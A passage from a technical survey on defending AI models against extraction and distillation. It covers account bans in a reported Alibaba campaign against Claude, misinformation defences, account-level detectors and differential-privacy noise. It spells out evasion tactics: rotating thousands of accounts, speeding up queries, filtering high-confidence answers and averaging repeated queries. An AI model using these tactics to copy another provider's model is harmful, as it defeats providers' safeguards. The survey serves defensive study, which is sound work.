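The value of such a ban depends on how long the operator stays offline. At the peak rate, Alibaba would have lost about 3 million exchanges, or 2% of the final total, for each day offline, and 14% for a full week. With a second pool ready, the interruption may have lasted only hours. Banning the accounts also could not take back the transcripts already collected, which Anthropic believes helped to train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7).

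Anthropic had given a much lower count for the same campaign in June, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. It told two US senators in a letter that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had made more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both counts are complete for their periods, at least 80% of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at an average of about 2.2 million a day, and the campaign would have grown much faster after that date. Or Anthropic may have reviewed its records and attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The difference matters for assessing the bans, because only the first explanation would mean that Alibaba expanded while Anthropic was already acting against it.

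### How many accounts a campaign needs

Faster bans would have made the campaign much harder to run. At the peak, 3,500 accounts made 3 million exchanges a day, or about 857 each. An account that lasts two hours at that rate collects about 71 exchanges. A campaign that wants *N* exchanges from accounts that each make *r* a day and last *t* days needs *N* / (*rt*) accounts. At the peak rate, collecting 151 million exchanges would take the following numbers of accounts.

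| Time before the ban | Exchanges per account | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 71 | 2.1 million |
| 1 day | 857 | 176,000 |
| 1 week | 6,000 | 25,000 |
| 30 days | 25,700 | 5,900 |

The last row is close to the size of Alibaba's first pool. The first row would require more than 160,000 new accounts a week for three months, more than OpenAI says it closes in a week across all campaigns. At an invented price of $5 per account, the accounts in the first row would cost $10.6 million instead of about $29,000. A large AI company could pay that, but it would probably have more trouble finding 2.1 million sets of contact and payment details that don't look alike. Any repetition among them would help the provider link the accounts.

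The calculation assumes that every account works at the peak rate. Over the three months, the campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. If it ran 3,500 accounts at a time, each would have made only 39 exchanges in two hours, and the operator would have needed 3.9 million accounts in total to replace them every two hours.

A more doubtful assumption is that the operator would not send queries faster in response. An operator who expects each account to last two hours can complete its 857 exchanges in that time by sending about seven requests a minute, which is easy for a program. The number of accounts needed then falls from 2.1 million to 176,000. Providers can prevent this by limiting how much a new account may use. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, so an operator who speeds up also becomes easier to detect.

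The result depends most on the accounts the monitor misses. Suppose it bans 99% of them after two hours, but the other 1% run for 30 days. The average account then collects about 328 exchanges instead of 71, and the campaign needs 460,000 accounts. The missed 1% supply 78% of the data. If the monitor misses 10%, the campaign needs only 57,000 accounts, and the missed accounts supply almost all its data. 许 reports two-hour bans for only some accounts, so Anthropic's average could be far from two hours. A provider in this position would gain more by finding the long-lived accounts than by banning the others in one hour instead of two.

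Long-lived accounts often send requests slowly. The rate of 857 a day is high compared with the other campaigns. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, ran 770,609 exchanges through an extraction system that rotated among 273 accounts over ten days, or about 280 per account per day. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 26 a day, and those in OpenAI's July case sent two a day. At two requests a day, an account banned after two hours would usually have sent one request or none. The provider can ban an account that early only if the first request reveals the extraction or if it can already link the account to others.

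### Making replacements harder to get

Banning an account achieves little if it is cheap to replace, so providers have begun to combine bans with restrictions on new accounts. One of Anthropic's new protections stops clients from altering the earlier part of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, and it applies to API accounts created after 31 August 2026. A distiller that loses an older account must therefore use a more restricted one, unless it can buy another old account. This should make old accounts more valuable to distillers and banning them more useful.

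Resellers are another source of replacements for banned accounts. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policies have required companies to get approval before selling others direct access to its models. Businesses that only build a model into their own application don't need approval. The rule gives OpenAI a reason to close an unapproved reseller's account without first proving that any of the reseller's customers is a distiller. Closing the account may also cut off customers who didn't know the reseller lacked approval.

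Some distillers don't need accounts of their own. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through outside applications or routing services that recorded the conversations and sold them. Banning SenseTime's accounts would not have stopped this. Anthropic would have had to act against the application or routing service, whose users might all have been asking questions for their own purposes.

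A company that bans a client may not cut off all of the client's access to its model, because many models are available through cloud platforms and aggregators as well as directly from the developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers whose systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. They recommend that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare the activity they see, because each may see only a small part of a campaign's traffic. OpenAI already shares indicators with other AI companies and advises developers to agree with their partners on when to take action against an account. Without such coordination, a distiller can keep using whichever route has the most lenient rules, or move to another company's model.

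Even coordinated bans do little more than remove the operator's accounts and interrupt its work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that considers current defences insufficient, discusses the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the US government to identify and punish foreign organisations that engage in adversarial distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. OpenAI said in November that it supports legislation allowing the government to sanction such organisations.

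## Sending wrong predictions to suspicious clients

An extractor notices a ban at once and can switch to another account. If the provider sends wrong answers instead, the extractor may keep paying for data that makes its clone worse. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) presents the best-known way to do this for image classifiers. The defence gives false predictions only for queries that look unlike the classifier's training data, on the theory that attackers depend on such queries and honest customers seldom send them.

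### How adaptive misinformation chooses an answer

Companies usually keep their training images private, so an attacker has to send other images. The KnockoffNets attack uses existing images of other subjects, while the attack on the digit classifier described earlier repeatedly altered a few genuine images. Both methods produce out-of-distribution queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi compared these queries with genuine images on a classifier of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. The classifier's top probability was usually high for the genuine images and much lower for the attackers' images.

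They describe the contest as two opposed objectives. Let *P* be the kind of images that the service is meant to handle, *f* the provider's classifier and *c* the clone. The attacker looks for the clone with the highest expected accuracy on images *x* drawn from *P*:

max E[Acc(*c*(*x*))]

The provider tries to make the same quantity as small as possible, while keeping its own accuracy at or above a minimum, *T*:

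min E[Acc(*c*(*x*))], subject to E[Acc(*f*(*x*))] ≥ *T*

The minimum lets the provider sacrifice some honest customers' accuracy for protection.

The suspicion test uses only the classifier's own output. For a query with class probabilities *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, it takes the largest:

*y*max = max(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ)

It then compares that number with a threshold, τ:

Det(*x*) = in-distribution if *y*max > τ, and out-of-distribution otherwise

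Raising τ catches more attack queries and more honest ones. (The paper's discussion describes this as lowering the threshold, which contradicts its own formula.)

The test fails if the classifier is confident about images that belong to none of its classes. To prevent this, the provider trains the classifier on outliers as well as on its usual data. Outliers are unrelated images for which the desired output is an even spread of probability over all the classes. The training loss has a term for each kind of image:

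E[L(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + λE[L(*f*(*x*′), *U*)]

Here *x* is a normal training image with label *y*, *x*′ is an outlier, *U* assigns equal probability to every class, *L* measures how far the output is from the desired one, and *λ* sets how much the outliers count. With ten classes, the second term is smallest when the classifier gives each class 10%. After this training, the classifier tends to have low confidence on unfamiliar images, including images from sources the provider never used.

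The false answers come from a second model, *g*, which the provider trains to be wrong. Ordinary training with cross-entropy minimises −log *g*(*x*, *y*), where *g*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Kariyappa and Qureshi use a reversed version:

loss = E[−log(1 − *g*(*x*, *y*))]

The loss is 2.30 when *g* gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.01 when that probability is 1%. Training therefore lowers the probability *g* gives to the correct class, without favouring any particular wrong class.

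The last step blends the two models' outputs into the answer that the client receives, *y*′:

*y*′ = (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*g*(*x*)

α = S(*y*max − τ)

S(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ν*z*))

S is a reversed sigmoid, a smooth curve that falls from 1 to 0 as *z* rises, and ν controls how steeply it falls. When the confidence equals the threshold, α is one half. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the change almost abrupt. As confidence rises from 0.005 below the threshold to 0.005 above it, the answer goes from 99.3% false to 99.3% the model's real prediction.

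The blending is easier to see with a gentler slope, such as a ν of 10. In this example, τ is 0.6 and the road-sign service distinguishes only speed limits of 50, 60 and 80. For a foggy photograph of a 50 sign, the honest output is (0.42, 0.35, 0.23) and the misleading one is (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). The confidence is 0.18 below the threshold, so α is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.8)), or about 0.86, and the client receives about (0.10, 0.18, 0.72). For a clear photograph with a confidence of 0.98, α is about 0.02, so the client receives nearly the honest output.

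If the foggy photograph came from an honest customer's car, the defence has turned a doubtful reading of 50 into a fairly confident reading of 80. Software that ignores readings below 60% confidence would discard the original reading but accept the false one. In the published version of the paper, Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that customers cannot use such a service if their later processing depends on the predictions' confidence.

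### What it did to clones and to the service

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four classifiers. They drew the training outliers from different datasets than the attacker's images, so no classifier had already been trained on the images used to attack it.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Outliers in training | Images used by KnockoffNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | Handwritten Japanese characters | Handwritten letters |
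| Clothing | 91.47% | Handwritten Japanese characters | Handwritten letters and digits |
| Ten kinds of objects and animals | 93.6% | Varied photographs from ImageNet | A dataset with 100 other categories |
| Flowers | 98.2% | Indoor scenes | Varied photographs from ImageNet |

The KnockoffNets attacker could send 50,000 queries. A second attacker started with 150 genuine images and expanded the set in six rounds of alterations. Both attackers used the same network design as the provider, which makes copying easier.

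According to the paper's summary, the defence lowered clone accuracy by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. Its most striking result was on the flower classifier, where the KnockoffNets clone was only 14.3% accurate. But at that setting the service itself was 91.1% accurate, seven points below its normal level, so a provider cannot count on holding a clone to 14.3% accuracy while keeping the loss for honest users under 0.5%.

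The main rival in these tests was prediction poisoning, a defence from 2019 that disturbs every answer:

*y*′ = (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + αη

Here α is a fixed amount of poison, and η is a set of probabilities chosen to push the clone's training as far as possible in the wrong direction. At the same 91.1% service accuracy, prediction poisoning left a clone of the flower classifier 63.6% accurate. With more poison, the service's accuracy fell to zero, while the clones of the digit and flower classifiers stayed near 50%. A clone can be right more often than the service because the poisoned probabilities still resemble the unmodified ones. If the correct class always comes a close second, the service's top answer is always wrong, but the clone can still learn from the other probabilities. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured this resemblance on the digit classifier and found that their own false answers resembled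 the unmodified ones much less than the poisoned probabilities did.

Adaptive misinformation also did far better against KnockoffNets than noise that preserves the top class. Attackers who trained on hard labels alone got worse clones than those who used the full probabilities. The defence had a smaller advantage against attacks that used altered images, where it did only about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better. In those attacks, hard labels sometimes helped the attacker.

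Kariyappa and Qureshi also ran an ablation study to see what each part of the defence contributed. On the digit classifier, they replaced the second model, *g*, with an untrained network that gave arbitrary answers. This weakened the protection, so training *g* to be wrong does help. They then removed the suspicion test and the outlier training, and mixed *g*'s output into every answer in a fixed proportion. The service's accuracy dropped steeply while the clone's remained high, much as with prediction poisoning.

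In the study, outlier training also reduced the clone's accuracy by itself. With no false answers, the clone of the clothing classifier was 65.87% accurate if the provider had trained the classifier normally and 39.47% accurate if it had trained it on outliers. The outlier-trained classifier gave nearly even probabilities for the attacker's images, so the clone learned little from them. A provider could get this benefit without deceiving anyone, although it would have to retrain the model.

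The reported loss of accuracy can understate how many honest queries receive false answers, because the test selects queries on which the classifier is unsure, and it would have got many of those wrong anyway. If it would have been right on 42% of them, a loss of 0.5 percentage points means that about 1.2% of honest queries received false answers. Customers whose answers would have been wrong anyway also lose the low confidence score that would have warned them. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a different defence for classifiers, makes the related criticism that several methods that alter probabilities do not guarantee the top answer for an individual query.

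Adaptive misinformation passes each query through the two models once, which less than doubles the computation. Prediction poisoning takes far longer because it has to calculate how each answer would affect a clone's training.

An attacker who knows about the defence can keep only the answers with high confidence, since those are more likely to be honest. Kariyappa and Qureshi accept that this can improve the clone, but they expect it to require many more queries because most of the attacker's images would still get false answers. They suggest making the honest answers less confident, or the false answers more confident, until the attacker can't tell them apart. The second option would give the car in the fog its wrong speed limit with even greater confidence.

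### From suspicious queries to suspicious accounts

The original design evaluates each query separately and keeps no record of who sent it. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting its queries among thousands of accounts, which is an advantage over bans and rate limits. But a single image is weak evidence, since an honest customer's photograph may differ more from the classifier's training data than an attacker's.

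Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, measured how much an account's history helps to detect attacks. They set several detectors to accept 95% of honest queries and counted how many attack queries each one accepted. A test of top confidence accepted 34% of the attack queries on the ten-object classifier and 91% on the clothing classifier. Their own detector, which looks at an account's recent queries together, accepted none on either. When the honest users of a digit classifier sent handwriting from a different source than the training data, the confidence test accepted 57% of the attack queries and the account-level detector accepted 8%. The confidence test in this comparison lacked outlier training, so Kariyappa and Qureshi's version, which had it, would probably have done better.

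VarDetect, Pal and colleagues' monitor, flags whole accounts instead of testing individual queries. It compares an account's queries with the classifier's training images using a network that compresses each image into 32 numbers. Pal and colleagues train this network to place the training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they need no examples of real attacks. VarDetect stops answering any account that crosses its threshold, so it blocks attackers rather than misleading them.

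The earlier road-sign results were typical. The table shows the clone's accuracy without and with blocking for two other classifiers, again for attackers with 100,000 queries.

| Attacker's queries | Clothing | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Random synthetic images | 25.33% → 7.56% | 50.71% → 14.57% |
| Altered genuine images | 84.66% → 75.50% | 71.12% → 41.38% |
| Unrelated photographs | 81.10% → 12.24% | 92.57% → 15.67% |

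Blocking was least effective against the attacker who queried with altered genuine images. VarDetect evaluates an account only after it has sent more than 100 queries, and the answers this attacker received before being blocked were enough to train a clone of the clothing classifier with 75.5% accuracy. Even an inaccurate clone can help an attacker design images that fool the original classifier. When the attacker queried with unrelated photographs, blocking left the clothing clone only 12.24% accurate, but 55.79% of the deceptive images made with it still fooled the original, compared with 78.74% without blocking.

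Pal and colleagues also tested accounts that mixed attack queries with ordinary ones. On the clothing classifier, their automated setting caught the attacks when they made up 15% of the traffic but missed them at 5%. An attacker may mix queries as a disguise, but traffic can also be mixed because one person is extracting the model through an account that innocent colleagues use. Any response to the account then affects the colleagues too.

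### Random labels for a flagged account

Mei and colleagues combine an account-level flag with false answers in a defence they call D-ADD. The paper *D-ADD* cited earlier is a longer version of the same work. The provider first runs the training images through the classifier's inner layers, which turn each image into a list of numbers called features. For each class, it stores the average of the features and a matrix that describes their spread. It also keeps the features of each account's latest queries, usually 64, and groups them by predicted class.

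For each class, the detector then calculates the distance between the account's images and the training images:

*d* = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½]

The symbols μᵣ and Σᵣ are the average and spread of the training images, and μₐ and Σₐ are those of the account's images. The symbol tr means the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the share of its queries in each class.

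With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the training images of one class have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the account's images in that class have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance is 9 + 1 = 10. If 48 of the account's 64 images fall in this class and the other 16 in a class with a distance of 2, the score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

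When the score exceeds a threshold, the client receives a random label. Mei and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier lost at most 0.01% of its accuracy on the training images. They then compared the defence with adaptive misinformation, using KnockoffNets as the attack.

| Classifier | Clone, no defence | Clone, adaptive misinformation | Clone, D-ADD | Service accuracy, before → after D-ADD |
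|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.23% | 83.5% | 12.08% | 99.21% → 99.21% |
| Clothing | 48.67% | 27.5% | 10.15% | 86.08% → 86.08% |
| Ten kinds of objects | 87.11% | 77.2% | 10.29% | 94.27% → 94.27% |
| 100 kinds of objects | 49.31% | 51.0% | 5.22% | 74.53% → 74.44% |
| Flowers | 82.35% | 27.2% | 5.88% | 88.82% → 88.82% |

D-ADD reduced most clones to chance accuracy, which is 10% for ten classes and about 6% for the 17 kinds of flower. Adaptive misinformation protected the flower classifier fairly well but gave no protection to the classifier of 100 kinds of objects. Random labels also work when the service returns only hard labels. Against one such attack, which used synthetic images, D-ADD lowered the accuracy of the clone of the ten-object classifier from 89.01% to 10.86%.

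The service accuracies in the table come from test images that closely match the training data, so they cover only the honest customers who are easiest to tell from attackers. Mei and colleagues found that honest images from other sources are harder to separate from attacks, but they do not report how often those customers would get random answers. The longer version, *D-ADD*, adjusts the features to allow for differences in background or image quality. It uses shorter histories of 16 or 32 queries, and the service loses 0.28 percentage points of accuracy on digits and 0.37 on the 100 kinds of objects, even with well-matched images.

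An account-level test also concentrates its mistakes on a few customers, much as refusal does compared with adding noise to every client's outputs. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, they receive only random labels, while the rest are unaffected. A query-level test spreads its false answers across more customers, although a fleet of cars in a foggy region would receive far more than its share.

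A provider could reduce both problems by giving false answers only when it saw both signs of extraction. A wrongly flagged car would still get the right answer for every clear photograph, while an extractor using unrelated images would tend to show both signs. The account's score could also set α in Kariyappa and Qureshi's formula, much as other designs use it to set the amount of privacy noise. Neither Pal and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues tested such a combination.

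### Is a false answer better than no answer?

An experiment by Mei and colleagues allows a rough comparison between deceiving an attacker and blocking it. They gave a KnockoffNets attacker a small number of genuine images and mixed these evenly among its other queries. They then compared a clone trained on all the answers with one trained only on the answers for the genuine images.

| Classifier and number of genuine images | All answers, no defence | All answers, D-ADD | Genuine images only |
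|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60 | 98.28% | 22.45% | 63.06% |
| Ten kinds of objects, 500 | 87.09% | 10.64% | 35.77% |
| Ten kinds of objects, 5,000 | 89.27% | 25.88% | 70.77% |

If the provider had blocked the second attacker after correctly answering its 500 genuine images, the clone would have been about 36% accurate. Random labels instead reduced its accuracy to about 11%, 25 percentage points lower. But the attacker can recover those 25 points by discarding every answer except those for the 500 genuine images. Deception therefore does more damage than blocking only while the attacker trusts the answers, or at least cannot recover the correct labels.

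Mei and colleagues consider the experiment a success because the extra queries made the clone worse, which removes the attacker's reason for sending them. They also show that a shorter history limits how many attack queries each genuine image can hide but makes the score less reliable.

An attacker who uses several accounts is a more serious problem for D-ADD than for the original adaptive misinformation. The provider fills each new account's history with training images so that honest newcomers do not trigger the alarm, but this also shields an extractor's first few queries on each account. *D-ADD* argues that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to exploit this. The campaigns of 2026 used thousands of accounts, so this requirement is no longer much of an obstacle for a large company, though it would still deter a small one.

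### Attackers with realistic data

The last row of the table shows that an attacker with 5,000 genuine images could build a clone that was 70.77% accurate from those images alone. Honest customers send the same kind of images. This is a larger difficulty because all the defences described so far rely on attack queries looking different from honest ones.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that this assumption is becoming less reliable. Companies now train large models on huge public datasets, and an attacker may own a similarly broad dataset that suits the task. Attackers who can make only a few queries also have good reason to choose relevant ones. *ADS-C* makes the stronger claim that detection based on out-of-distribution queries is futile against attackers with in-distribution data. The assumption is still common. For example, *Defending against Model Extraction for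 GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects models that classify networks of linked items, assumes that the defender knows attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution.

*D-ADD* answers the objection by arguing that an attacker with enough data from the right source doesn't need extraction to train a comparable model. This is convincing if the attacker's data already has labels. But an attacker with only the images still needs labels from the provider, and buying them through queries may be much cheaper than paying people to produce them. MixMatch, which the proof-of-work puzzles hardly slowed down, was an attack of this kind.

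MISLEADER, Cheng and colleagues' defence, has no suspicion test. The provider replaces its original classifier with a new one that gives similar answers to honest customers but is harder to copy, and serves it to everybody. To train the replacement, *d*, the provider simulates an attacker whose clone, *c*, learns from *d*'s answers:

min over *d*, max over *c*: E[L(*f*(*x*), *d*(*x*))] − λE[L(*c*(*x*′), *d*(*x*′))]

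The first term measures how far the replacement's answers are from the original's on normal training images, *x*. The second measures how far the simulated clone is from the replacement on *x*′, training images that the provider has cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured to stand in for the attacker's queries. Training alternates between the two models. The clone takes a few steps towards the replacement, then the replacement moves closer to the original on normal images and further from the clone on altered ones. The number λ sets how much weight the provider gives to making the replacement hard to copy.

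Cheng and colleagues train three replacements with different network designs and average their probabilities. They found that a clone copies a model best when the two share a design, so a mixture of designs should be harder to match. Accuracy for honest customers also rose, from 94.91% to 95.46% on ten kinds of objects and from 76.71% to 78.15% on 100 kinds, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several models. A comparison with three averaged models that had no defence would be more informative, because those might have been more accurate still.

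This defence is much weaker than D-ADD against attacks that D-ADD can recognise. The table shows clone accuracy for the ten-object classifier before and after each defence. The two papers used different original networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Attack | D-ADD | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | 87.11% → 10.29% | 85.39% → 54.85% |
| Synthetic images, soft labels | 91.12% → 10.46% | 87.36% → 40.70% |
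| Synthetic images, hard labels | 89.01% → 10.86% | 84.67% → 71.04% |

The gap arises because D-ADD can give flagged accounts useless answers, since few honest customers are expected to receive them. MISLEADER gives everyone the same service, so its answers have to remain good. MISLEADER is weakest when the attacker uses only hard labels, because most of the changes that make copying difficult are in the probabilities.

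Cheng and colleagues did not directly test the attacker that motivates their work. Their attackers used synthetic images or, for KnockoffNets, a substitute dataset that they describe as similar to the training data. An attacker with genuine images would be harder to stop, because the replacement classifier has to label such images correctly for honest customers and so would also label about 95% of the attacker's images correctly. Distorting the probabilities might deprive the attacker of some information beyond the labels, but the attacker could ignore the probabilities and train on the labels.

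If the provider treats an extractor and an honest customer alike, any method of falsifying the extractor's labels will also falsify the customer's. To mislead only the extractor, the provider needs evidence from outside the images, such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic used to link accounts.

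## Adding privacy noise as the monitor's score rises

A provider that cannot tell an extractor from an honest customer can still estimate how much each customer has learned about the model. It can then return random errors more often as that estimate rises. Customers who have learned little get nearly exact answers, and the provider doesn't have to decide who is an extractor. The method for adding this noise comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect the people in a dataset.

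### From a person's record to a decision boundary

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let *D* and *D*′ be datasets that differ in a single record, and let *A* be a procedure that adds noise to its output. *A* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every possible output *t*,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*A*(*D*) = *t*] / Pr[*A*(*D*′) = *t*] ≤ e^ε

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of 2.7. A smaller budget requires more noise.

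The simplest such procedure is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each person gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer otherwise. To meet the definition, *p* / (1 − *p*) must equal e^ε, so *p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or about 73% at ε = 1. Anyone who answered yes can say that chance flipped their answer. The researcher, who knows the error rate, can still estimate how many people in the group would truthfully say yes.

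A model owner instead wants to hide the decision boundary, the line in the input space where the classifier's label changes. The boundary is a pattern across many answers, and randomized response was designed to keep such patterns recoverable. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, accordingly lists extraction among the threats that differential privacy was not originally meant to counter.

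Protecting the training data and protecting the model can require noise on similar answers. *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) protects the people in the training data. It calculates a level of confidence above which removing any one person's record could not change the label. Answers above that level reveal nothing about an individual, so only those below it get noise. But an extractor can still use the exact answers to copy the model.

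Providers can also add the noise during training. According to *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026), this smooths the decision boundary and widens the gap between the original model and a clone built with the same number of queries, but it also makes the original less accurate. Providers cannot adjust this noise for a single suspicious account.

### Noise near the boundary

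In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) adapted randomized response to protect the decision boundary of a two-class model. Their boundary differentially private layer sits between the model and the client and adds noise only in a zone around the boundary, because many attacks search there for pairs of similar inputs with different labels.

The provider chooses the zone's width, Δ. To check whether a query lies in the zone, the layer moves one input value at a time up and down by Δ and runs the model on each altered query. If the label changes for any of them, the original query is in the zone. A mushroom classifier with 113 inputs needs up to 226 of these runs per query.

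The guarantee concerns pairs of queries in the zone. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be their true labels and *A*(*y*₁) and *A*(*y*₂) the labels that the client receives. The layer must satisfy

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*y*₁ = *y*₂ | *A*(*y*₁), *A*(*y*₂)] / Pr[*y*₁ ≠ *y*₂ | *A*(*y*₁), *A*(*y*₂)] ≤ e^ε

The client therefore cannot be very sure whether the boundary runs between the two queries. To achieve this, the layer keeps each label with probability

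*p* = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 1, this is 84%, higher than the 73% of ordinary randomized response, because the client is comparing two noisy labels. The comparison is right if both labels are true or both are false, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. The layer therefore protects the comparison as much as randomized response protects a single answer.

Outside the zone, the client receives exact labels, so an extractor can still learn roughly where the boundary lies. The privacy definition covers only two answers at a time, so it doesn't establish Zheng and colleagues' claim that the extractor can never learn more than that, however many queries it sends. In their main tests, ε was 0.01, and the layer left about 53.5% of the labels in the zone unchanged. That is better than chance, so an extractor can combine thousands of these labels to estimate the true boundary.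 Clone quality levelled off within the 20,000 queries they tested, so the defence was useful at that scale, but this doesn't establish a permanent limit.

The experiments used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and small neural networks. The models classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous on one dataset and predicted whether an adult earned over $50,000 on the other. For queries in the zone, the layer reduced the clone's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points. More than 80% of all answers stayed unchanged, except with logistic regression on the income data.

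The results were weaker for images. In a longer journal version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues extended the layer to several classes by swapping the true label with that of the nearest other class. When an attacker queried random images, the clone's agreement fell by only about 1.5 points. When the attacker chose images near the boundary, it fell by 4 points for digits and 2.7 for everyday objects.

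The journal version also replaces the fixed zone with noise that grows steadily towards the boundary. The privacy budget for a query is ε times its distance from the boundary, divided by Δ. This cut agreement for logistic regression by up to 4 points more than the fixed zone did, but it causes some errors far from the boundary. With ε at 0.16 and Δ at 1/8, the layer would still change about 12% of labels at a distance of 1, on inputs scaled from −1 to 1.

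### Why repeated answers defeat fresh noise

If the provider draws new noise each time, a client can repeat a query and take the majority answer. With ordinary randomized response at ε = 1, each answer is right 73% of the time, but the majority of 25 independent answers is right about 99% of the time. The boundary layer's answers are each right 84% of the time at that ε, so nine are enough to reach about 99%. Even at ε = 0.01, the client would need only about 1,100 answers from the boundary layer.

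In *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested this on logistic regression models behind the boundary layer. On the mushroom data, the clone's agreement rose from 61% after 1,000 queries to 88% after 20,000. They attribute this to the constant privacy budget, which gives every repetition of a query the same distribution of noise. Simple models are especially exposed because they have few parameters to recover. A logistic regression with 46 inputs has only 47, so an attacker can repeat each useful query many times.

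The obvious remedy is to return the same noisy answer each time. Zheng and colleagues had already included this in the original layer, which stores each noisy label and reuses it if the query is repeated. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes the repeated-query attack as defeating the layer "without caching". The attack is therefore much weaker evidence against the original layer than against a version that adds fresh noise to every answer.

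A stored answer only helps if the provider recognises the query. An exact-match cache treats a photograph with one slightly changed pixel as a new query, so its answer gets fresh noise. The provider could round inputs before looking them up, but rounding coarsely enough to catch every variation would treat some inputs as identical even though they belong on opposite sides of the boundary. Coarse rounding would also hurt the self-driving car, because a fixed error would persist in every picture of a sign, while the car could correct fresh errors by majority vote over many pictures.

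The cache must also cover all accounts. If each account has its own, 25 accounts can collect the 25 independent answers. But a shared cache conflicts with noise that depends on the client, since an honest customer might receive a wrong label that the provider had stored for a suspect. The provider could use a secret key to turn each input into a fixed number between 0 and 1, and change the label whenever that number is below the account's error rate. Accounts with the same error rate would then get the same answer. A new account with a low rate would still get a more reliable one.

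Averaging may be less of a worry because, as *CREDIT* (2026) points out, repetition uses up queries. An attacker who repeats every query ten times can make only a tenth as many different ones. *CREDIT*, which adds noise to a model's outputs so that its owner can later identify copies, finds that this loss of variety outweighs the benefit of cleaner answers. The argument is good for a complex model with a tight limit on queries, but less reassuring for a model with 47 unknown numbers.

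An attacker can also reduce the noise without repeating a query exactly, because fitting a clone to many neighbouring queries has a similar effect to averaging repeated answers. Always giving the same answer to a repeated query does not prevent this. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses the effect for models that predict a number. If the model changes smoothly and has two inputs, and the noise is independent for each query, the clone's squared error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/2), where *n* is the number of queries, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. If the noise is instead correlated over long distances, the squared error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−γ), where γ can be small. At a γ of 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many queries.

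Correlated noise would therefore handle near-duplicates better than a cache does. But honest customers whose queries are all similar would also get errors in the same direction, which they could not average out.

### Estimating how much a client has learned

The other way to counter repetition is to add more noise as a client learns more, which requires an estimate of what it has learned. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor that makes this estimate for decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests until it reaches a final group, called a leaf. The monitor trains its own tree on a client's queries and the model's answers, then measures how well that tree separates the classes in a validation set, *S*.

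The measure uses entropy, which is highest when the classes are evenly mixed and zero when only one is present:

Entropy(*S*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of items in class *i*. The tree divides *S* into leaves *S*ₗ, and its information gain is the resulting drop in entropy:

gain = Entropy(*S*) − Σ (|*S*ₗ| / |*S*|) Entropy(*S*ₗ)

The extraction status is the gain of the client's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree. A validation set split evenly between two classes, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit. If the client's tree divides it into two equal leaves, each 80% pure, its gain is 0.28 bits. If the owner's leaves are 95% pure, the owner's gain is 0.71 bits. The status is then 39%, even though the client's tree already labels 80% of the items correctly, so a provider that read the status as the clone's accuracy would react far too late.

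A second method uses the owner's tree instead of a new one. For each leaf, the monitor records the range of input values that the client has queried. It calculates what share of each class's region of the input space those ranges cover, then averages the shares, weighting each class by how common it is.

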